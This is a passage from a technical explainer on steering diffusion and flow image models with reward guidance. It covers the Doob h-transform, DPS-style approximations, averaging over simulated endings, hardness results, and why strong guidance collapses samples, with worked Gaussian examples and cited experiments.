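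To see where $h$ comes from, take outputs from the tilted distribution, add noise to them, and work out the density $q_t$ of the noisy samples. With $p(x_t\mid x_0)$ for the Gaussian that adds the noise,

$$q_t(x_t) = \int \frac{p(x_0)\,e^{\lambda r(x_0)}}{Z_\lambda}\,p(x_t\mid x_0)\,dx_0 = \frac{p_t(x_t)}{Z_\lambda}\int p(x_0\mid x_t)\,e^{\lambda r(x_0)}\,dx_0 = \frac{p_t(x_t)\,h(x_t)}{Z_\lambda}.$$

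The middle step is Bayes' rule. Taking logarithms and differentiating removes the constant $Z_\lambda$:

$$\nabla\log q_t(x_t) = \nabla\log p_t(x_t) + \nabla\log h(x_t).$$

The left side is the score that a diffusion model would learn from training on the tilted distribution. Adding $\nabla\log h$ to the base model's score at every step therefore generates samples from $q_\lambda$ without training a model on tilted data. This construction is known as the Doob $h$-transform.

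In the Gaussian example with base distribution $N(0,1)$ and reward $x$, the clean outputs reachable from $x_t$ have mean $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_t$ and variance $1-\bar\alpha_t$. This gives $\log h = \lambda\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_t + \lambda^2(1-\bar\alpha_t)/2$, so the guidance term is $\lambda\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ for every $x_t$. This term is almost zero at the start of denoising, when $x_t$ is almost pure noise, and grows to $\lambda$ at the end.

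Exact guidance samples $q_\lambda$, so it lies on the best possible reward-against-KL curve at every $\lambda$. It multiplies the base model's probability of a whole denoising path by $e^{\lambda r(x_0)}/Z_\lambda$. This factor depends only on the final output, so the KL divergence between the guided and base path distributions equals the KL divergence between their output distributions. When guidance falls below the curve, the main cause is a poor estimate of $h$, though errors in the learned score and the use of finitely many denoising steps also contribute.

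For this result, *Inference-Time Alignment for Diffusion Models via Variationally Stable Doob's Matching* (Chang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) assumes Novikov's condition, a technical requirement that rules out guidance so large that the reweighted path probabilities no longer add up to one. The result also has a more practical condition on the starting noise.

### Why the sampler must forget its starting noise

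The reweighting in Doob's theorem applies to whole paths, including their starting points. Each starting point $x_T$ is weighted in proportion to $h(x_T)$, which favors noise that leads to better outputs. A real sampler skips this weighting and starts from ordinary Gaussian noise. This causes no error if $h$ is the same at every starting point, as it is when the starting noise carries no information about the final output. Researchers call a sampler with this property memoryless.

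The property depends on how much fresh noise the sampler adds along the way. The original 1,000-step sampler retraces the noising process in reverse, and almost nothing of an image survives that process, so the sampler is very nearly memoryless. Many samplers for flow models add no noise at all, and then the starting noise determines the output completely. For flow models that mix noise and data in the proportions $1-u$ and $u$, with $u$ rising from 0 to 1, Dandapanthula and Boffi use the memoryless noise level

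$$\sigma_u = \sqrt{2(1-u)/u}.$$

This is infinite at $u=0$, so the noise erases the starting point in the first moments of sampling. In practice, the sampler can skip the noise and follow a deterministic path, adding $\frac12\sigma_u^2\nabla\log h$ to the model's velocity, provided that $h$ averages over the outputs a memoryless sampler would reach.

The infinite value makes the early steps numerically unstable, so practitioners use milder schedules. Dandapanthula and Boffi worked out the resulting error for a Gaussian base and the reward $-(x-a)^2$. With base variance 1 and $\lambda = 0.5$, tilting moves the mean halfway to $a$ and reduces the variance to 0.5. If the starting noise still has a correlation of 0.5 with the output, then by their formulas the mean moves only 43% of the way and the variance is 0.51. The guidance is slightly too weak, whereas the usual approximations of $h$ tend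 to make it too strong.

### The reward at the denoised estimate

Diffusion Posterior Sampling, or DPS, replaces all the possible endings with their average. Its original purpose was to recover an image from a damaged measurement, such as a blurred photograph. In that setting the reward is the log-probability of the measurement given the image, and at $\lambda=1$ the tilted distribution is the Bayesian posterior. The same approximation works for any differentiable reward:

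$$h(x_t) \approx e^{\lambda r(\hat x_0(x_t))}, \qquad \nabla\log h(x_t) \approx \lambda\,\nabla_{x_t} r\big(\hat x_0(x_t)\big).$$

*Sequential Posterior Sampling with Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that the formula for $\hat x_0$ introduces a second approximation by using the learned score in place of the true one.

DPS thus leads to the plain form of reward guidance from the first section. In pseudocode, one step is:

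```
function guided_step(x_t, t, s):
    eps    = noise_network(x_t, t)
    x0_hat = (x_t - sqrt(1 - abar[t]) * eps) / sqrt(abar[t])
    R      = reward(x0_hat)
    g      = gradient of R with respect to x_t
    z      = standard Gaussian noise (zero at the last step)
    base   = (x_t - c[t] * eps) / sqrt(alpha[t]) + sigma[t] * z
    return base + s * g
```

If the approximation were exact, the right guidance scale would be $s_t = \lambda(1-\alpha_t)/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, which is $\lambda$ times the factor that multiplies the score in the base model's own step. Practical methods usually treat $s$ as a free parameter.

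The fourth line of the function takes the most computation because $\hat x_0$ depends on $x_t$ through the noise network. *Gaussian is All You Need* (2024) notes that the approximation may also be inaccurate early in sampling, when the denoised estimate is blurriest. Near the end of sampling, only one final sample is still possible, so the estimate is almost exact.

### Why the guidance scale is not λ

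DPS averages the endings and then applies the reward. The lookahead function applies $e^{\lambda r}$ to each ending and then averages. Return to the single pixel that is $-1$ or $+1$ in the clean data, with $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$ and a noisy value of 0.5. The chance of $+1$ is 80.4% and the denoised estimate is 0.61. Let the reward be the pixel's value and let $\lambda=5$. Then

$$h = 0.804\,e^{5} + 0.196\,e^{-5} \approx 119, \qquad \text{while DPS gives}\quad e^{5\times 0.61}\approx 21.$$

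Nearly all of the 119 comes from the good ending, because the exponential makes a good ending count thousands of times as much as a bad one.

Guidance uses the gradient of $\log h$, so a constant factor between the two numbers would be harmless. The gradients differ too, though, and by an amount that depends on where the sample is:

| Noisy value $x_t$ | Chance of $+1$ under the base model | Exact guidance $\nabla\log h$ | DPS guidance $\lambda\nabla r(\hat x_0)$ |
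|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.55 | 4.45 |
| −0.5 | 20% | 2.27 | 4.45 |
| −1.5 | 1.4% | 2.78 | 0.40 |

Matching exact guidance would require multiplying the DPS gradient by 0.12 in the first row and by 7 in the last, so no single guidance scale works for both, even with the reward, the noise level and $\lambda$ fixed. In the first row, exact guidance stays below 0.56 however large $\lambda$ becomes, because steering can at most raise an 80% chance to 100%. The DPS gradient, by contrast, grows in proportion to $\lambda$.

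Expanding the logarithm for small $\lambda$ shows when the two agree:

$$\log h(x_t) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[r(x_0)\mid x_t] + \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[r(x_0)\mid x_t] + \dots$$

DPS omits the variance term, which matters most when steering is strong and the outcome is still uncertain. Its version of the first term is correct only if the reward of the average ending equals the average reward of the endings. This holds for a linear reward but can fail badly for others. If the reward were the square of the pixel, both endings would have a reward of 1 and exact guidance would be zero. DPS would assign the grey estimate a reward of 0.37 and push the pixel away from grey for no benefit.

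Rescaling the guidance causes a further mismatch, even with a perfect gradient. In the first row of the table, exact guidance for $\lambda=1$ is 0.46. Multiplying it by five gives 2.32, but the correct value for $\lambda=5$ is only 0.55. In *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) propose a method with this kind of multiplier. They train a network for the score of a reward-reweighted distribution, subtract the base model's score, and add the difference to the sampler with a weight that the user can change without retraining. They prove that the guidance raises the expected reward. This is a weaker guarantee than sampling from the tilted distribution, and it doesn't establish how much the sampler diverges from the base model to achieve the increase.

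### Repeated steps and cheaper gradients

In *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023) wanted to steer denoising with any existing network, such as a face recogniser or an object detector. Earlier classifier guidance required a classifier trained on noisy images, which few people have. Like DPS, Universal Guidance evaluates the network on the denoised estimate, and it adds two refinements.

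The first works directly on the clean estimate, taking $m$ gradient steps from $\Delta=0$ to find a change $\Delta$ that makes $\hat x_0+\Delta$ score well. It then shifts the noise prediction by $-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t/(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\,\Delta$ so that the sampler moves toward the improved image. The gradient steps don't pass through the diffusion network, so each takes little compute. But the search just looks for the highest score near $\hat x_0$ and doesn't use $\lambda$. On Stable Diffusion, Bansal and colleagues found ordinary guidance sufficient and set $m=0$.

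The other refinement repeats each step. After moving from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$, the sampler adds noise to return to level $t$ and tries again, for a total of $k$ tries. Bansal and colleagues introduced this because guided images often had artifacts, and sometimes lowering the guidance strength did not produce images that were both realistic and faithful to the constraint. Under exact guidance, repetition would not change the distribution, since denoising and renoising a sample from $q_t$ gives another sample from $q_t$. With approximate guidance, each repetition gives the base model another chance to correct the image, but also uses the same flawed estimate of $h$. With $k=10$, the setting used for segmentation maps, sampling takes ten times as many network evaluations.

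In their notation, exact guidance has strength $\lambda\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. They used $10\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ for CLIP similarity and $400\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ for segmentation, which nominally correspond to $\lambda=10$ and $\lambda=400$. Because the gradient has errors and steps are repeated, we cannot infer from these values which tilted distribution the samples come closest to.

FreeDoM and MPGD (Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion) reduce the computation. FreeDoM still backpropagates through the diffusion network but repeats steps only in the middle of denoising, where the content of the image takes shape. MPGD differentiates the reward with respect to $\hat x_0$ and moves $\hat x_0$ directly, so it needs no backward pass through the diffusion network. Both methods still need a differentiable reward and still evaluate it on one average image.

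The backward pass that MPGD drops does carry useful information. By the chain rule, the DPS gradient is the gradient at the clean estimate multiplied by

$$\frac{\partial \hat x_0}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathrm{Cov}[x_0\mid x_t].$$

The covariance is large in directions where the clean output is still uncertain under the base model and near zero where the output is almost determined. Multiplying by it steers the sample through changes that are plausible under the base model. Without it, the reward can move the sample just as strongly in directions that lead away from realistic images.

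### Averaging over simulated endings

A closer approximation draws $k$ possible endings $x_0^{(1)},\dots,x_0^{(k)}$ from the clean outputs reachable from $x_t$ and averages outside the exponential, as the definition requires:

$$\hat h(x_t) = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k e^{\lambda r(x_0^{(i)})}.$$

The reward model now receives finished images instead of blurred averages. Sampling these images at every denoising step is difficult because it must take little compute and allow gradients to pass through.

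GLASS flows, as Dandapanthula and Boffi describe them, draw each ending by running a second, inner denoising process from fresh noise. This inner process has to produce images consistent with $x_t$, which the base model was never trained to do. GLASS flows therefore treat $x_t$ and the inner noisy sample as two independent noisy measurements of the same clean image. Together they are equivalent to a single, less noisy measurement, which the base model can already denoise. For example, if both have a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the combined measurement has a ratio of $\sqrt2$. The method needs no training, but every outer step now contains $k$ inner runs.

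Meta Flow Maps and Diamond Maps replace the inner run with a learned map that jumps from noise to a possible ending in one or a few steps. This moves part of the computation into training the map, but a considerable amount remains. Dandapanthula and Boffi used a Diamond Map with five inner steps for FLUX.1. With 28 denoising steps and eight endings at each, that comes to 1,120 inner steps per image, not counting the backward passes. A related method, flow map reward guidance, follows the base model's deterministic path to a single ending and backpropagates through it.

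With one ending, the estimate of $\log h$ is $\log e^{\lambda r} = \lambda r$. Its average is $\lambda$ times the expected reward, so the variance term is missing again. For the pixel at $x_t=0.5$ and $\lambda=5$, the true $\log h$ is 4.78. The estimate averages 3.04 with one ending, 4.40 with two and 4.73 with four, so a few endings are enough there. At $x_t=-1.5$, only 1.4% of endings are good, but the average inside the logarithm depends mostly on them. A sample of eight endings has no good ones 89% of the time, and the estimate is then $-5$, while the true value is 0.75.

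### Training a network to predict the lookahead function

Chang and colleagues' method, Doob's matching, learns $h$ in advance. It draws clean outputs from the base distribution, adds noise, and trains a second network to predict $e^{\lambda r(x_0)}$ from the noisy version. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the conditional average, which is $h$ by definition. Training uses only the reward's values, so it works with rewards such as JPEG file size or the output of a physics simulation.

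Guidance depends on the gradient of $h$, so a network can estimate the values of $h$ accurately and still give inaccurate guidance. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with the function $\sin(nx)/n$. As $n$ grows, its values shrink to zero, but its slope $\cos(nx)$ keeps oscillating between $-1$ and $1$. A network with small ripples like these would have a low training error but useless gradients. They therefore penalize the squared gradient of the network, which suppresses the ripples but introduces a small bias, and prove that the value and gradient then both converge.

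In high dimensions, the guaranteed error shrinks slowly as training data increases. With $n$ training samples in $d$ dimensions, the bound on the guidance's squared error shrinks roughly like $n^{-2/(d+8)}$. Halving the bound takes 32 times as much data when $d=2$, and about $10^{16}$ times as much when $d=100$. If the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace, the rate depends on the dimension of that subspace instead. This is more promising for images, though real images don't lie in a flat subspace. Strong steering also makes the regression harder. For a reward between 0 and 1, the training targets can differ by a factor of 148 at $\lambda=5$ and almost 500 million at $\lambda=20$, so a few rare outputs dominate the fit. A new reward or a new $\lambda$ also requires new training.

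### When no fast method can sample the tilted distribution

Each of these approximations gives up accuracy or requires a lot of computation, and complexity theory shows that this is unavoidable in general. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, asked which rewards permit an efficient algorithm that samples approximately from the tilted distribution for every base model, assuming that the model's scores are exact and its outputs are bounded.

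Linear rewards do. If $r(x)=v\cdot x$, the score of the noisy tilted distribution is

$$\nabla\log q_t(x) = \frac{\lambda v}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} + \nabla\log p_t\!\left(x+\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\,\lambda v\right).$$

The sampler evaluates the base model's score at a shifted point and adds a constant. This gives exact guidance with one network evaluation per step and no backpropagation or simulated endings. In the first row of the pixel table, it gives exactly the 0.55 that DPS missed. Some rewards in real use are linear in the pixels, such as the average blueness of an image. Dandapanthula and Boffi tested that reward, but on FLUX.1, which denoises a compressed representation in which the reward is not linear. The shift can also be large. For the pixel, it moves the query from 0.5 to 4.04, where the base model almost never has samples and a learned score may be wrong.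 Moitra and colleagues leave the effect of score errors open.

*The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026), by the same researchers, extends the positive result to convex rewards that depend on only $k$ directions in the output space. Its algorithm bounds the reward from above with a smooth maximum of linear functions. Tilting by this bound gives a mixture of linear tilts, which are easy to sample, and a final accept-or-reject step corrects for the gap between the bound and the reward. The number of linear functions can reach $(1+4LR)^k$, where $L$ is the steepness of the reward and $R$ is the range of the outputs along those directions. For $LR=10$, that is 1,681 functions with two directions and about $10^{16}$ with ten.

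By contrast, Moitra and colleagues prove that even the concave reward $-(w\cdot x)^2$, a quadratic that depends on a single direction, is intractable for some base distributions and vectors $w$ unless NP ⊆ BPP. That inclusion would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check also has a fast randomised algorithm, which hardly any computer scientist expects. The proof encodes the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers, such as 3, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, can be split into two groups with equal sums. The base model generates random strings of $+1$ and $-1$, which assign each number to a group, and $w$ is a multiple of the list. The reward is highest when the two sums are equal. If the multiple is large enough, a sampler for the tilted distribution would almost always return an equal split when one exists, which would solve an NP-hard problem.

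No fast method can sample the tilted distribution accurately for every base model and reward, whether it uses best-of-N or any other approach. Exact guidance would sample this distribution, so no fast method can compute $\nabla\log h$ accurately in every case either. The rewards DPS was designed for are concave quadratics when the measurement is linear and its noise is Gaussian.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that steering an image generator by ImageReward is hard. With the same concave reward and a Gaussian base, the problem has a simple closed-form solution. The construction also needs exponentially large coefficients. An algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of those coefficients remains possible, although Moitra and colleagues think it unlikely. Weak steering is easy. For a reward $r$ between 0 and 1 and $\lambda=3$, drawing finished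 outputs and accepting each with probability $e^{\lambda(r-1)}$ samples the tilted distribution exactly. This takes at most about 20 draws on average for each accepted output.

The difficulty also depends on measuring closeness by KL divergence. Moitra and colleagues show that concave rewards become tractable with a Wasserstein penalty, which grows with the distance each sample moves, because the solution moves every base sample to a nearby point with a higher reward. The resulting distribution can be quite different from the tilted one. In their example, the base distribution has clusters at $-2$ and $2$, and the reward is highest at 2. The KL solution makes the cluster at 2 more probable, while the Wasserstein solution moves samples from around $-2$ to around 0, where the base model rarely generates anything.

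## Why does strong guidance collapse the samples?

Strong guidance collapses the samples mainly because practical methods estimate the lookahead function from one or a few guesses at the final output, which Dandapanthula and Boffi call a plug-in estimate. They show that this estimate goes wrong even with a Gaussian base, a quadratic reward and exact scores, so the collapse does not require a complicated reward or a badly trained network. Within a cluster of similar outputs, the samples overshoot and bunch together. Guidance can also fail to move samples toward a better cluster that is far away.

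### How much narrowing the reward itself requires

Some loss of variety is correct. Take a base distribution $N(0,\sigma^2)$ and the reward $-(x-a)^2$, which is highest at a target $a$. Tilting gives another Gaussian, with

$$\text{mean} = \frac{2\lambda\sigma^2}{1+2\lambda\sigma^2}\,a, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{1+2\lambda\sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma=1$, $a=3$ and $\lambda=1$, the mean moves from 0 to 2, the variance falls from 1 to 0.33, and the KL divergence from the base is 2.2 nats. A perfect sampler would therefore lose two-thirds of the base model's variance, and no other distribution with that divergence has a higher average reward. This reward penalises distance from the target on either side, so spread lowers the average. The linear reward in the earlier Gaussian example has no such penalty, so tilting by it shifts the distribution without narrowing it.

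Narrow samples therefore count as evidence of failed guidance only if they are narrower, or further from the base, than the tilted distribution with the same average reward.

### Overshooting and shrinking within a cluster

Dandapanthula and Boffi solved this example for guidance that simulates one possible ending at each denoising step. They used the deterministic sampler with the memoryless noise level and let the step size go to zero. The random errors of the individual endings then average out over the many steps, and only the systematic error remains. The guided samples are again Gaussian, with

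$$\text{mean} = \sqrt{\pi\lambda\sigma^2}\;e^{-\lambda\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{erfi}\big(\sqrt{\lambda\sigma^2}\big)\,a, \qquad \text{variance} = \sigma^2 e^{-2\lambda\sigma^2},$$

where $\mathrm{erfi}(z) = \frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\int_0^z e^{s^2}ds$. The mean passes the target once $\lambda\sigma^2$ exceeds about 0.85. The variance falls exponentially in $\lambda$, while the variance of the tilted distribution falls only like $1/(2\lambda)$.

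The values in the table below are calculated from these formulas with $\sigma=1$ and $a=3$. The base model's average reward is $-10$. The last column gives the lowest KL divergence at which any distribution could match the guided samples' average reward.

| $\lambda$ | Tilted mean and variance | Guided mean and variance | Guided average reward | Guided KL (nats) | Lowest KL for that reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
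| 0.5 | 1.50, 0.50 | 2.17, 0.37 | −1.05 | 2.55 | 2.53 |
| 1 | 2.00, 0.33 | 3.23, 0.14 | −0.19 | 5.78 | 4.36 |
| 3 | 2.57, 0.14 | 3.78, 0.002 | −0.62 | 9.66 | 3.18 |

At $\lambda=0.5$, guidance tilts the samples more than intended but uses little more KL divergence than its reward requires. The samples are close to those of an exact tilt with $\lambda=1.22$, so comparing methods by reward and KL divergence would reveal almost no problem. At $\lambda=1$, guidance has a KL divergence of 5.78 nats, while an exact tilt with $\lambda=4.55$ reaches the same reward at 4.36 nats. By $\lambda=3$, the curve of reward against KL divergence has turned downward. The average reward is lower than at $\lambda=1$, and the divergence is three times the minimum needed for that reward.

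Best-of-N can match the average reward of $-0.19$ that guidance reaches at $\lambda=1$ while diverging less from the base model. By numerical integration, this takes about 210 draws and gives a divergence of 4.36 nats, almost exactly the minimum for that reward.

The waste at $\lambda=1$ comes from the overshoot, not the narrowing. The exact tilt with the same reward has mean 2.70 and variance 0.10, which is even narrower than the guided samples. But the guided samples centre on 3.23, beyond the target, where the base model generates very little. At $\lambda=3$, the narrowing adds to the waste because the samples have almost no spread and still miss the target.

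Let $m$ and $s^2$ be the mean and variance of the endings that the base model could still reach from the current noisy sample. Exact guidance pulls toward the target in proportion to $\lambda(a-m)/(1+2\lambda s^2)$, while single-ending guidance pulls in proportion to $\lambda(a-m)$, which is too strong by a factor of $1+2\lambda s^2$. At $\lambda=1$, this factor falls from 3 at the start of denoising to 1 at the end. When the endings are widely spread, some already lie near the target, and the exponential in the lookahead function gives them most of the weight. Moving the average ending closer to the target therefore matters less than it would if there were only one possible ending.

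In this example, applying the reward to the denoised estimate, as DPS does, gives the same guidance on average. The spread of the endings doesn't depend on the noisy sample, so it doesn't affect the gradient. The formulas for the collapse therefore apply to DPS too.

The mean overshoots the target for a separate reason. Guidance moves the average ending toward $a$, but while noise remains, the average ending lies closer to the centre of the base distribution than the point where the deterministic path will finish. When the average ending reaches 3, the path is therefore heading beyond 3, and later steps correct only part of the error. Flow map reward guidance never overshoots, because it evaluates the reward at the end of the deterministic path. But its variance is $\sigma^2 e^{-2\pi\lambda\sigma}$, which is 0.002 at $\lambda=1$ in this example, so its samples collapse even faster.

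In more than one dimension, the variance formula holds separately along each independent direction of the base distribution. Single-ending guidance can therefore make the directions that varied most in the base model's outputs vary least. Suppose that $\lambda=1$ and the base has variance 0.5 in one direction and 3 in another. The tilted distribution has variances of 0.25 and 0.43, so the second direction still varies more. Single-ending guidance leaves variances of 0.18 and 0.007, so the second direction now varies less.

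Milder noise schedules make guidance slightly too weak, which offsets part of this error. If the starting noise and the output have a correlation of 0.5, the paper's formulas give a mean of 2.03 and a variance of 0.22 at $\lambda=1$. These are much closer to the tilted distribution's mean of 2.00 and variance of 0.33 than the memoryless schedule's values are. But this cancellation is accidental and fails at $\lambda=3$, where the same correlation gives a variance of 0.011 instead of the tilted distribution's 0.14.

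### Why more simulated endings help slowly

Averaging over $k$ simulated endings recovers exact guidance as $k$ grows without limit, but exponential weighting can only emphasise endings that the sampler has drawn.

Guidance steers toward the plain average of the possible endings when it uses one ending, and toward a weighted average of the drawn endings when it uses $k$. Along any direction, that weighted average can't exceed the largest of the $k$ draws, and the expected maximum of $k$ standard Gaussian draws is at most $\sqrt{2\log k}$. So using $k$ endings can shift the target by at most $\sqrt{2\log k}$ standard deviations on average.

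Exact guidance often needs a larger shift. Early in denoising, with $\lambda=1$, $s=1$ and the target at 3, the exponentially weighted average of all possible endings lies 2 standard deviations from the plain average, so this bound requires at least 8 endings. With the target at 6, the shift is 4 standard deviations and the minimum is almost 3,000 endings. The minimum grows exponentially with the square of the distance.

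Dandapanthula and Boffi extend the argument to the finished samples. They pair each sample guided by $k$ endings with one guided by a single ending, and prove that the distance between the two is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log k}$. The constant depends on $\lambda$ and the base variance but not on the number of dimensions. Using 64 endings instead of 8 takes eight times as many simulations and raises this limit by 41%.

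The theorem limits how much extra endings can help, but it doesn't show that eight endings are useless. In a two-dimensional test with a base variance of 0.5, a target 2.5 away and $\lambda=3$, the formulas predict that single-ending guidance gives a variance of 0.025, a fifth of the correct 0.125. The simulated samples bunched together as predicted, and extra endings did not help.

### Reward damping

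Since single-ending guidance is too strong by a known factor in the Gaussian example, dividing by that factor corrects it. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward damping. With $u$ rising from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished output, they replace $\lambda$ with

$$\lambda_u = \frac{\lambda}{1+2\lambda s_u^2}, \qquad s_u^2 = \frac{\sigma^2(1-u)^2}{(1-u)^2+u^2\sigma^2}.$$

With $\lambda=\sigma=1$, the reward strength starts at one-third, reaches one-half at the midpoint and ends at 1. The correction takes no extra computation. A smaller constant $\lambda$ can't replace it, because $\lambda=0.55$ gives the right variance of 0.33 but a mean of 2.32 instead of 2.

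The schedule is exact only if the base is a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, the reward is the quadratic one above, and the sampler is memoryless. If the variance differs between directions, no single schedule is right for all of them. For a real image model, $\sigma$ becomes another setting to tune, with $\sigma=0$ giving no damping. Dandapanthula and Boffi also tried a reward with two peaks, approximating the exact tilt with 1,000 endings per step, and found that damping only partly corrected the bunching. Damping does not fix flow map reward guidance even in the Gaussian case, because no single multiplier corrects both parts of that method's error.

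Damping also weakens guidance most at the start of sampling, when the output's cluster is determined, so it can't be expected to fix missed clusters.

### When a better cluster is far away

Suppose the base distribution has two equally likely clusters, $N(\mu,\sigma^2)$ and $N(-\mu,\sigma^2)$ with $\mu>0$, and the reward is 0 for positive outputs and $-R$ for negative ones. Under the tilted distribution, the probability of a positive output is $1/(1+e^{-\lambda R})$, or 95% when $\lambda R=3$. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that under guidance with any finite number of endings, it is only 50%. If a user makes $n$ guided runs and keeps the one with the highest reward, the probability rises to $1-2^{-n}$, which is 94% for four runs and 97% for five. In their simulation, the output was positive 50.2% of the time with single runs and 93.1% of the time with the best of four.

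The guidance in this example is zero, so the guided runs are base-model runs, and choosing the best of them is ordinary best-of-N with a pass-or-fail reward. This is exactly optimal here because, with only two reward levels and random tie-breaking, selection changes only the share of outputs at each level, and every such change is a tilt. Choosing the best of four runs samples from the tilted distribution with $\lambda R=\log 15$, or about 2.7.

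The complete failure of guidance depends on the reward being flat everywhere except for a jump at zero. Every simulated ending lands on a flat part, so its gradient is zero however many endings the sampler draws. The lookahead function is $h = P+(1-P)e^{-\lambda R}$, where $P$ is the probability that the base model's output will be positive, given the current noisy sample. This function changes smoothly as the sample moves. Exact guidance uses its slope, which the sampler misses when it differentiates the reward at individual endings.

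If a ramp replaces the jump, however steep the ramp is, single-ending guidance is no longer zero. On average it is about $\lambda R\,\nabla P$. Like DPS in the single-pixel example, this is too strong for samples already heading to the better cluster and too weak for those heading away from it. A steep ramp would also make the gradient very noisy, because few simulated endings would land on the ramp.

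An experiment by Dandapanthula and Boffi with a smooth reward supports this milder conclusion. They put the clusters at $-5$ and 5 and used a bell-shaped reward centred at 3. Guidance sent more samples to the positive cluster, and selecting the best of several runs increased that share further. So guidance can influence which cluster a sample reaches when the reward has a useful slope, but it lacks the exponential weighting that would let a distant cluster's high reward outweigh its low probability.

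### Checkerboards and readable signs

Dandapanthula and Boffi next trained a small flow model on points spread evenly over the 18 filled squares of a checkerboard. The reward was a bell-shaped bump of width 1.5 around one point, with $\lambda=10$. For comparison, they drew exact samples from the tilted distribution by accepting or rejecting base points.

Guidance here left the samples too spread out. The total variance, summed over the two coordinates, was 0.46 for the exact samples, 1.93 with one simulated ending and 1.40 with eight. The bump is nearly flat in the distant squares, so samples there received little guidance and stayed where they were. Total variance can therefore be a misleading test for collapse, because samples may bunch inside each cluster while too many clusters remain. Combining damping with a choice among several runs brought the samples closer to the tilted distribution.

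In one test, FLUX.1 generated images from a prompt for a roadside diner with a neon sign reading ECLIPSE DINER. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images, judged whether each picture clearly showed a neon sign with ECLIPSE as its main readable text. The reward was the model's log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". Spelling suits the question about clusters because small changes to a garbled sign seldom make it readable. The table gives the average probability of "Yes" when a user keeps the best of $n$ images, estimated from 20 images per method.

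| Method | $n=1$ | $n=4$ | $n=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
| Guidance, one ending | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
| Guidance, eight endings | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| Guidance, one ending, damped | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

A single guided image scored lower than an unguided one on the reward that guidance was meant to raise. The difference is about 2.4 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The result looks like the $\lambda=3$ row of the Gaussian table, where excessive guidance also lowered the reward. Dandapanthula and Boffi describe it as reward hacking, but it is not over-optimisation in the usual sense, because the measured reward fell.

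Selection helped every method. The best of four base-model images scored higher on average than a single image from any form of guidance. At $n=16$, the four methods are indistinguishable within the reported uncertainty. The best of 16 images from a pool of only 20 is also nearly the best of the pool. At $n=1$, damped guidance scored only about one standard error higher than the base model.

The test does not isolate the effect of the extra endings or of damping. Guidance with eight endings used $\lambda=50$, while the other two methods used $\lambda=100$, so its better score may come from weaker guidance rather than the extra endings. The damped runs used $\sigma=0.1$, which holds $\lambda_u$ near 33 until about the last tenth of the path. Guidance acted for only five steps near the start, so damping in effect divided the reward strength by three. The experiment also rescaled every gradient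 to unit length, so its values of $\lambda$ set the size of each guidance step and do not identify a tilted distribution.

When a user selects among guided runs, the best-of-N formula gives the divergence from the guided distribution. The divergence from the base model also depends on how far guidance moved the selected outputs. Best-of-N can choose a better cluster from those the guided runs reach, but it can't restore variety that guidance has removed from all of them.

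### Do guided samples stay where the base model generates?

A worse failure than bunching would be for a guided sampler to produce outputs that the base model could never generate, which would make the KL divergence infinite. *On the Robustness of Distribution Support under Diffusion Guidance* (Cao, Wu and Chandramoorthy, 2026) proves that this does not happen for a related kind of guidance, which steers toward a label such as "dog" instead of a reward.

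The base distribution here is a mixture with one component per label. Each component occupies its own bounded, convex region, and the regions do not overlap. At each step the sampler adds $\gamma\nabla\log p(\text{label}\mid x_t)$ to the base score, where $\gamma$ is the guidance strength. Setting $\gamma=1$ samples from the label's own distribution, and practitioners use larger values to get more typical examples. For every $\gamma\ge1$ and every starting point, the distance between the sample and the target label's region goes to zero as denoising finishes, whether the sampler is deterministic or random.

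The target region is convex, so at each moment the average of the clean outputs still possible under the target label lies inside it. The sampler pulls the sample toward that average. When $\gamma$ exceeds 1, it also pushes the sample away from the other labels' averages, which might drive it out of the target region on the far side. Cao and colleagues show that the pull eventually outweighs the push, because the pull grows without limit as the noise vanishes.

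The theorem assumes exact scores and sufficiently small steps, and strong guidance can make both harder to satisfy. It moves samples to noisy states that were rare in training, where the learned score may be poor, and the steps may have to shrink as $\gamma$ grows. Cao and colleagues attribute implausible outputs at high strength to score errors and coarse steps, but leave the effect of realistic score errors open.

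The proof doesn't cover reward gradients, but part of its reasoning should still apply to them. Outside the base model's region, the score pulls samples back increasingly strongly as the noise vanishes, while the gradient of a smooth reward stays bounded. Even if this argument can be made rigorous, it would not rule out collapse, because a sampler that produced the same picture every time would satisfy the theorem if that picture lay in the target region.

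### Bounded collapse under classifier-free guidance

The most common form of guidance in image generation uses no reward. Classifier-free guidance runs the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\text{guided velocity} = \gamma\,v(x_t\mid\text{prompt}) + (1-\gamma)\,v(x_t).$$

Setting $\gamma=1$ gives the ordinary prompted model. For larger $\gamma$, the nominal target is the prompted distribution tilted by the reward $\log p(\text{prompt}\mid x)$ with weight $\lambda=\gamma-1$. The sampler does not reach this target, because noising the tilted distribution differs from combining the noised prompted and unprompted distributions.

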